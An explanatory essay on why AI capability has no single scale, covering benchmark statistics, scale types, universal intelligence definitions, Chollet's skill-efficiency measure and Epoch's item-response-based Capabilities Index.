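# Measuring AI capability: why no single scale exists, and what human-expert baselines and loss leave out

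## What a benchmark score can and cannot tell

A benchmark for artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside researchers run different AI systems on the same tasks and compare the results. Some benchmarks test school arithmetic, while others test graduate-level science or the ability to repair faults in real software. Each covers a small part of what AI systems do, so people who want to know how capable a system is overall, or how quickly AI is improving, have looked for a single number that measures this. Several are in use, but none has become a standard unit for AI capability as the degree is for temperature. Part of the problem is that most of them are based on benchmark scores.

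Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into the phenomenon its makers want to measure, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the stored one. The usual summary is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

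Another 1,000 questions from the same source would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error of a score s on n questions is roughly the square root of s(1−s)/n, which is 1.3 percentage points here. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. With 200 questions, it would be 5.5 points. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models (AI systems that produce text) and found that only 16% used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare results.

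Accuracy also treats every question as equally informative, so a model that misses ten trick questions gets the same score as one that misses ten basic ones. Jo and Wilson (2026) conclude in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a score is an inference about capability, and that anyone who reads it as a direct measurement has already assumed a theory of what being capable means.

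### One model, several scores

A language model on its own only produces text. To take a test, it needs a harness, which is software that presents the tasks, supplies tools, manages the model's memory and sets how many tries it gets. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, warns that choices at every stage affect the result and make any two scores hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

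The harness matters more when the model has to act and not just answer. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks on a computer's command line, and Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists results for pairs of model and agent program, because the program can change the outcome. The computing resources available also affect the score. Anthropic ran one of its Claude models on one version of Terminal-Bench with the same harness under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits, and success rates rose as the limits loosened. Under strict limits, a momentary jump in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits by the same method.

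Chance also affects scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, with three models and two harnesses. Scores from a single run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so a reported gain of two or three points may be noise.

The number of attempts can matter far more than that. A model that solves each task 30% of the time scores about 30% if it gets one try per task. The same model scores about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if it gets five independent tries and one success is enough.

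A human baseline is the score a particular group of people got on a benchmark, and it depends on who they were, how much time they had and whether they could look things up. A claim that a model performs at "human level" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people the model was compared with. About a third of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review compared models with a human baseline. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did not use human baselines in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* because such baselines are often unavailable or inconsistently measured.

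### Order and size

When two systems have taken the same test under the same conditions, the type of scale determines what arithmetic we can meaningfully do with their scores. The classification of scales most people still use comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without settling the question. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed to sort scales by which changes to the numbers leave a scale as good as before.

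An ordinal scale gives only an order. Mineral hardness is an example, because if all the numbers were squared, the harder mineral would still have the higher one. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in the number also mean equal differences in the thing measured. The step from 10 to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 to 30 °C, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. Saying that one temperature is twice another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which has one, the change from 10 to 20 °C is a rise of about 3.5%.

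Suppose one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4. The first pupil has 50% more correct answers, because counting is a ratio scale, but that doesn't mean she is 50% better at maths. If the teacher adds ten easy questions and both pupils get all of them right, the scores become 16 and 14 out of 20. The first pupil is still ahead, but her lead has shrunk from 50% to 14%, and from 20 percentage points to 10, although neither pupil's ability has changed. Stevens later classed raw scores as ordinal, in a 1959 table that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces.

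Statisticians have long objected to treating this classification as a set of strict rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it as a guide for statistical software, and Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results. Researchers can therefore still average benchmark scores, but the scale type affects what they can claim from the results. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another needs more support than calling it "better".

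### Two steps from score to claim

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, explains why the extra support is so hard to find. Every claim about capability requires two inferences. The first is from the score to the ability being tested, such as from marks on a maths paper to skill at maths questions. The second is from that ability to whatever we care about, which might be good mathematics or useful work for an engineer.

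Sometimes both steps are short. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because running time is very nearly what "fast" means. A stopwatch can also measure a footballer's running speed, and faster footballers are better players, other things being equal, but nobody thinks that a footballer who runs 10% faster is 10% better at football.

Scores can support claims about order even when they are only loosely related to what we want. If higher scores tend to go with more ability, and more ability with more of what we want, then the higher scorer is probably the better system. Lewis asks only that these correlations be positive, which is a little generous. Suppose that score and ability correlate at 0.9, that ability and usefulness do too, that the errors at the two steps are independent and that everything follows a bell curve. Then the higher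 scorer of two systems picked at random is also the more useful one about 80% of the time. With correlations of 0.6, the figure falls to 62%, not far above chance. If the errors are not independent, for instance because a developer has trained a model for the test at the expense of other work, even the order can come out wrong.

Claims about how much an ability has improved need a nearly lawlike link between scores and ability. If three successive models score 20, 40 and 60%, their underlying abilities could be 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress, or 1, 2 and 10, which is accelerating progress. Lewis suggests that an autopilot may be equally useless until its success rate reaches the last fraction of a percent, whereas any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs may transform the field, with further gains a bonus. The same rise in score could therefore be a huge advance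 in one case and close to nothing in the other.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence for it. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, where the second of Lewis's steps would be shortest. A benchmark's flaws can be mundane. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems are now used to test AI, does not allow calculators, so its problems contain numbers that are easy to work with. A model's success on them is a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers.

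Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly, and differently from benchmarks with other labels. Rankings agreed about as well between "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks as within each group. BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to be mislabelled. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

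Reasoning and knowledge scores may rise and fall together because models differ in size, so the correlation does not show that the two abilities are the same thing in a language model. The openly available models in the sample ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and large models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. Scores that move together are easy to summarise in a single number, but it remains unclear what that number measures.

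### The two ends of the scale

Benchmarks also fail at their extremes. A floor effect occurs when a test is too hard to register differences among weak systems. If a job has ten stages and only the finished job counts, a model that completes nine stages scores zero, the same as a model that completes none. A later rise from 1% to 2% does not mean that the model has become twice as capable. A ceiling effect occurs when a test cannot separate strong systems. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, notes that two systems that score 99% on such a test may differ in ability. Gains must also shrink as scores approach 100%, even if the systems keep improving, so a flattening curve on an old benchmark is not evidence that AI progress has stalled.

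A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. This differs from reaching human level, since models can pass a human baseline and still have scores that are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. They then computed exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. The result is 1 when there is no gap and close to 0 when the gap is large. By this index, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

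That count deserves some caution because it depends on how the formula treats the number of questions. The formula uses the square root of that number so that very large tests don't dominate. A benchmark of 10,000 questions on which the top five models score from 90 to 92% then gets an index of 0.78, which counts as high. With the full number of questions, its index would be practically zero. The index seems to rank benchmarks more reliably than it measures how saturated each one is. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number across their whole sample, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. Most of the others moved only to a neighbouring class.

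Saturated tests drop out of use. Several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that was a standard benchmark for years, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Developers may have other reasons to leave a result out, but a record of progress over many years still has to be pieced together from different tests given to different generations of models.

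### Why people want one number anyway

Instead of a single number, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones and putting sample outputs side by side to show how much better models have become. But people still need numbers to make some decisions. Someone choosing between two models only needs to know which is better, so an ordinal scale is enough. A forecaster also needs to compare the sizes of gains, because saying that progress is speeding up means saying that this year's gain was larger than last year's. A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires extra precautions. That level has to mean the same thing for the next model as for this one, and somebody has to know what a system at that level can do.

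Researchers have tried three ways to express AI capability as a single number. The first is to combine scores from many benchmarks into a composite index, as Epoch AI does. The second is to compare models with people. Some researchers divide a model's score by a human baseline, so that 100% stands for human performance, while the research organisation METR uses a time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how many hours they take skilled people. The third is to use a model's loss, the average error in its predictions of the next piece of text, instead of tests of skill, in the hope that a model that predicts text better is also better at the things people want from it.

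## A mathematical definition of intelligence as one number

These three methods all start from data about existing systems. Another way to get a single number is to define intelligence mathematically and then work out how to measure it. Legg and Hutter (2007) did this for machines of any kind in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of the phrase into mathematics and called the result universal intelligence.

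### Reward in every environment

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person, and its environment is whatever it acts on. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number for how well things are going, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar for each right guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count can learn to guess zero or two. Chess fits the same scheme if winning brings a reward.

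Legg and Hutter then had to decide how to add up rewards over time, since some agents start badly and do well later. The usual method shrinks later rewards at a fixed rate, but then the agent in effect ignores everything beyond a certain horizon, and some tasks need a longer one. They avoided this by admitting only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect there. Its universal intelligence is a weighted sum of these values:

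Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the agent's value in it. E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could simulate. They may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weights sum to at most 1, so the score Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

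### Why simple environments count for more

Equal weights are impossible because E is infinite, and any fixed positive weight would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. An agent never sees its whole environment and has to guess the rest. Because simple environments have more weight, an agent that guesses simple explanations does better on average, even though some of its guesses are wrong.

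An environment's weight depends on how long it takes to describe, not on how hard it is to do well there, so a simple environment isn't necessarily easy. Legg and Hutter also describe a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect result.

The formula gives sensible results for some simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It weighs every computable environment by its complexity and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did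 not know how humans would rank, but thought they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them by 2^(−K). A preference for simple explanations is often useful, but that does not show that 2^(−K) is the right amount of preference.

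### Why nobody can compute the score

Finding a short program for an environment puts an upper limit on its complexity. To know the complexity exactly, we would also have to know that no shorter program computes the environment. We can't always establish this by running all the shorter programs, because some of them never stop and no general procedure can identify which ones. The complexity function is therefore not computable, and neither is Υ.

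Legg and Hutter saw this as a limit on tests, not a fault in the definition. Similarly, mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although no test can check for every possible pattern. A practical test could sample many environments and replace K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe universal intelligence as "only asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value, but no one can tell how close it has come.

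The C-Test, a set of letter puzzles by José Hernández-Orallo, was the closest thing to a usable test that Legg and Hutter knew of. It measures each puzzle's complexity with a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity (K). The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter: m) has complexity 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter: g) has complexity 12. The test gave plausible results when people took it, but it only measures how well they spot patterns. Legg and Hutter wanted a test in which the agent's actions change what happens next.

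### The choice of machine

Even if we could compute K, its value would depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure program length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the same environment can require programs of different lengths on different machines. A universal machine can simulate any other by running a translator program, so changing machines alters complexity by at most the length of a translator. A translator of a thousand bits hardly matters for a file of a billion bits, but complexity is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a change of 10 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 1,024. Most of the score comes from the environments with the shortest programs, where a change of a few bits affects the score most.

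Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. On one machine, X has complexity 1 and Y has complexity 3, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.125. On another machine, the complexities are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score when X is simpler | Score when Y is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2125 | 0.475 |

Agent A's score on the first machine is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625, more than twice B's. On the second machine, B's score is nearly three times A's, although neither agent's behavior has changed. Even an ordinal scale requires a fixed order, and here the order depends on the machine. Combining benchmarks into a practical index also requires choosing weights, but that choice is easier to see.

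*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of machine can push AIXI's score close to zero. One of its constructions starts with an AIXI built for an ordinary machine and adds an environment in which that AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. On a machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight, that AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.99.

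Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as anything can. Their proof uses an environment that works normally while the agent behaves in the chosen way, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. If the machine gives that environment enough weight, departing from the chosen way is almost never worth the risk. An AIXI built for such a machine can then score close to the lowest possible intelligence when measured on an ordinary one. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

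The usual reply is that nobody would pick such a machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected that switching between these would change the scores of highly intelligent agents little. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Their results show that some machines give absurd rankings, but all sensible machines might still give similar ones.

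But someone still has to decide which machines are sensible. Markus Müller tried to derive the answer from how easily universal machines can simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. We could instead require short translators to and from a trusted machine, but then we would have to choose the trusted machine. The requirement may not exclude much anyway. For example, one machine makes AIXI follow a chosen rule as long as AIXI expects the rule to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. By Leike and Hutter's figures, this machine can run an ordinary machine's programs with about seven extra bits. A translator in the other direction has to include the rule, but a rule like "do nothing" is very short. The appeal to natural machines is reasonable up to a point, but it depends on a judgement about which machines are natural, and the mathematics does not settle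 that.

### No free lunch

Some critics have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorem, associated with the mathematician David Wolpert. In one version, a learner sees the correct labels for some items and has to predict the rest. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states the theorem for a uniform distribution, in which every way of labelling the items is equally likely. Every learning method then has the same expected error on the unseen items as random guessing, which is 50% with two labels and 90% with ten.

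Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten zeros and ones, only two begin with nine zeros, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all sequences are equally likely, both endings are equally likely, so the first nine digits don't help predict the tenth. Giving simpler sequences more weight can make 0 the more likely ending, because a program that prints ten zeros can be shorter than one that prints nine zeros and a one.

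Legg and Hutter answer that the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to their measure because it does not weight environments equally. The theorem also does not prevent a benchmark from being useful, since real tasks are not a uniform sample of all logically possible tasks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how real problems are distributed and how well a learner's built-in assumptions fit them.

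The theorem is still a problem for anyone who wants a measure free of assumptions. In the settings it covers, all methods have the same average score when every problem is weighted equally, so any difference between their averages comes from weighting some problems more than others. The theorem doesn't determine whether the weights should be based on simplicity, usefulness to people or something else.

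### Skill per unit of experience

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought that people should set them. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also objects to treating performance as intelligence, because developers can raise performance with built-in knowledge or enough training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

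Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averaging over possible courses of training, each task contributes

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not get from its initial state and the simplest program that handled all its training examples. If that program also passes the final test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution already present in the system before training, and experience is the relevant information that is new to the system as it trains. Suppose two systems each start with prior knowledge of 0.2 and reach the same skill on an equally difficult task. If one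 needs experience of 0.4 and the other 1.0, the totals are 0.6 and 1.2, so the faster learner scores twice as high.

The two definitions give very different results for a gigantic table of stored answers. Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent if it worked in enough environments, and they say explicitly that its inefficiency does not matter. Chollet's formula would give it a score close to zero because its builders put in the solutions before the test. Legg and Hutter's definition is more useful for measuring what a system can do today, while Chollet's is better for judging how it will cope with a task its developers did not foresee. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue, takes the middle position that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but probably not all there is to it.

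Chollet's measure needs even more choices than Legg and Hutter's. Someone has to pick the set of tasks, the value of each task and the level of skill that counts as solving it. Chollet calls the task values subjective and thinks tasks relevant to people are the only workable basis for comparison, since human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest known methods when the goal is the longest route. The formula also measures difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it is uncomputable and requires a reference machine.

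For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar prior knowledge and comparing how much experience each needs to reach a set level of skill on the same tasks. The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of this proposal, use puzzles that assume only basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and space. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

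## Epoch's index: one number from many benchmarks

Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both need quantities that nobody can compute. Epoch AI instead uses existing benchmark scores to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index gives each model a single number, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method. Epoch and Google DeepMind did the research jointly, and Google DeepMind funded it.

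The method is close to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it were one question, and assume that scores follow this formula:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty should score 27%, a model one unit above it 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. If the slope is 2, a model only half a unit above the difficulty should score 73%. A steep slope means the questions are all about equally hard, so models go from failing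 most of them to passing most of them within a short range of capability.

### How overlapping tests connect the models

Suppose four models took an easy test, a hard test or both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | 95% | 50% |
| D | not taken | 73% |

We can set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Model A then has a capability of 0, B has 2 and C has about 3. Because C scored 50% on the hard test, that test's difficulty must also be about 3. B is one unit lower and scored 27%, which is what a slope of 1 predicts. D scored 73%, so it is one unit above the test's difficulty, at 4. D is four units above A, although they have no test in common. We can compare them only because models such as B and C took both tests.

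Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared errors plus a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these do little to link the benchmarks.

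Setting the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 was an arbitrary choice. If we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, the gaps between them stay the same, so the predicted scores do too. The predictions also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. We therefore need two anchors to fix the scale, just as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch's published index uses a different zero and unit, and GPT-5 scores 150 on it. Neither zero means "no capability", so we can't say that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4.

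Changing the anchors does not affect the ratio between two gaps, so the method can describe a rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On a benchmark as steep as WinoGrande, a year's gain would raise a model's score from 50% to 63%.

Estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are less reliable. If every model scores close to zero, the scores look much the same whether the test is slightly too hard or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

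### Does one factor mean one ability?

The best argument for the index is that models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others. Without that pattern, a single number would not be useful. Across benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. The index also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete and was not used to build the index. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 62%.

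Psychologists found long ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and IQ summarises that tendency. Lewis compares Epoch's index to IQ and accepts that a single axis describes both people and language models fairly well. He objects mainly to the distances along that axis.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single factor is enough to explain models' benchmark results. They compared six theories of what lies behind the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking built from six benchmarks. They hid some of the answers and measured how well each theory could separate right ones from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90. Six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark, scored 0.95 but could not explain why the benchmarks correlate with one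 another. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark also scored 0.95, and it reproduced the correlations much better.

So one number captures a large part of the pattern, but each benchmark also measures something of its own. The sample is unusual because many of the models are modified copies of a few originals. Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did.

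Even a strong common factor does not prove that a single ability is behind it, since large models tend to do better at nearly everything. In Hardy and colleagues' data, model size was linked to about 40% of the variation. The amount of training text could have the same effect. Models trained on more text will know more law, chemistry and French, even though knowing French doesn't help with chemistry.

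Benchmarks can also correlate because they share a format. Desai and colleagues found that, in some cases, benchmarks with the same scoring format ranked models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Some of what looks like general capability may therefore be skill at a type of test, such as multiple choice. The researchers also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, so a single number would summarize safety less well than capability.

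A common factor also depends on who takes the tests. Lewis expects it would be much weaker if language models took IQ tests or people took AI benchmarks. He thinks each group has its own axis because people have similar brains and language models are similar to one another. A model's position on the language-model axis is therefore a poor guide to how it compares with a person.

Epoch's data show signs of a second dimension. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with those their formula predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which combines text and images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google have different priorities. Someone who wants a model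 for programming could choose the wrong one by relying on the index, which is why some researchers prefer a profile of separate abilities.

### Weights and votes

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that is simpler than Epoch's: a weighted average of benchmark scores, with weights the company chooses. This method is easy to understand and to criticise, but the choice of weights can determine which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 80% on coding and 40% on images, and another scores 60% and 65%. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, by 62.5 to 60. If coding counts for 70%, the first scores higher, by 68 to 61.5.

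Epoch's method also weights benchmarks, although nobody sets the weights by hand. A benchmark influences a model's estimated capability most when a small change in capability would change the score a lot. For benchmarks with the same slope, one on which the model scores 50% has nearly six times as much influence as one on which it scores 88%. Doubling a benchmark's slope quadruples its influence at the midpoint. This sensibly discounts tests that are too easy or too hard for a model, but the index still depends on which benchmarks people have built and run, so mathematics will shape it if half of them test mathematics.

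Another option is to ignore the scores and combine only each benchmark's ranking of the models. This is like an election with benchmarks as voters and models as candidates, and it has the same well-known problems. Suppose model X beats model Y on three benchmarks out of five. A third model, Z, is then added, and the order becomes X, Y, Z on the three benchmarks that X won and Y, Z, X on the other two. If first place earns two points, second place one and third place none, X gets 6 points and Y gets 7. Adding Z has put Y ahead of X, even though Z did worse than Y on every benchmark.

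A different points system would not solve the problem in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings of three or more candidates has a serious flaw. If the method always produces a full ranking and never overrules a unanimous vote, either one voter decides everything or the order of two candidates sometimes depends on how voters rank a third.

Rankings can still be enough to guide research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, describes how a neural network beat all other programs in 2012 on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. That result helped start the deep learning boom. Researchers did not need to know how much capability a percentage point on ImageNet represented to see which method to work on, although the network's wide margin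 must have made the decision easier.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to Epoch's method, because the method uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Using the gaps requires an assumption about how much capability each one represents.

### The curve sets the distances

That assumption is in the link function, the curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Ho and colleagues used the logistic curve because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S shape as models improve. Other S-shaped curves give different distances. For example, the complementary log-log curve, 1 − exp(−e^x), rises slowly from 0% and approaches 100% quickly. The table shows how much capability a model needs to gain, in each curve's own units, to go from 27% to 50% and from 50% to 88%.

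| Curve | From 27 to 50% | From 50 to 88% | Second step ÷ first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Its mirror image | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |

Suppose a developer's models scored 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark in three successive years. Under the logistic curve, the second increase represents twice as much progress as the first, but under the complementary log-log curve it represents only 1.4 times as much.

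Each of these curves is a natural choice for some benchmark tasks. If a model can try many ideas and needs only one to work, and more capable models have more good ideas, its chance of success can follow the complementary log-log curve. If a single mistake ruins a long job, and more capable models make fewer mistakes, that curve's mirror image fits better.

The data do not settle the question either. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, and Lewis notes that the two versions fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. Chess had a similar problem with Elo ratings, which predict a game's result from the gap between the two players' ratings. Elo originally used a bell curve, but weaker players won more often than it predicted, so a logistic curve replaced it. Chess has enough games to reveal such differences, whereas AI benchmark results are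 too few and too noisy at the extremes.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly small problem when the same curve applies to every benchmark. A different curve would change some of the gaps between neighbouring models, but a chart of the last few years would look much the same. He notes that the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so the chart mostly shows their order. A ranking would be a bad measure of the speed of progress, though, because if a company released one large improvement as a hundred small ones, its models would climb a hundred places instead of one.

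He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, differing only in slope and difficulty. On the logistic curve, going from 50 to 73% takes the same gain in capability as going from 73 to 88%. That would have to hold for a maths exam, a test of common sense and a set of programming jobs. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the scores show the order of the models but not the distances between them.

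We could instead use only benchmarks with the same slope. One more unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every benchmark, which gives the unit a clear meaning. This is a real interval scale, but it measures success at answering benchmark questions. As with raw scores, we would still have to ask whether equal steps in that success are equal steps in ability.

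People's impressions of the models are one of the few outside checks on the numbers, and the two have disagreed at least once. Many users felt the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but Ho and colleagues' method made the later step about twice as large as the earlier one. They suggested that many smaller releases in between had made GPT-5 less of a surprise, or that the estimates for old models were poor because they had little data. Lewis thinks the disagreement may not need explaining, since the method's distances come from its assumptions. Epoch's published index now starts at about GPT-4, so it no longer shows the earlier step.

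### New tests for new models

To avoid floor and ceiling effects, benchmark makers aim for questions that the best current models get right some of the time. Lewis argues that this makes progress hard to measure, because the benchmarks change along with the models. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became more sensitive to small improvements, scores could keep rising at the same pace.

In principle, the fitted slopes correct for this, but they depend on models that took both old and new tests, and those models often score near the maximum on the old ones. In the example with four models, the hard test's slope depends on how far C is above B, which we know only from their scores on the easy test (95% for C and 88% for B). Suppose A, B and D came out one year apart. With C at 95%, progress in the second year is about the same as in the first. If C had scored 93%, progress would have slowed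 by 40%, and with 97% it would have sped up by almost 50%. Two percentage points is about the margin of error on a test with 500 questions.

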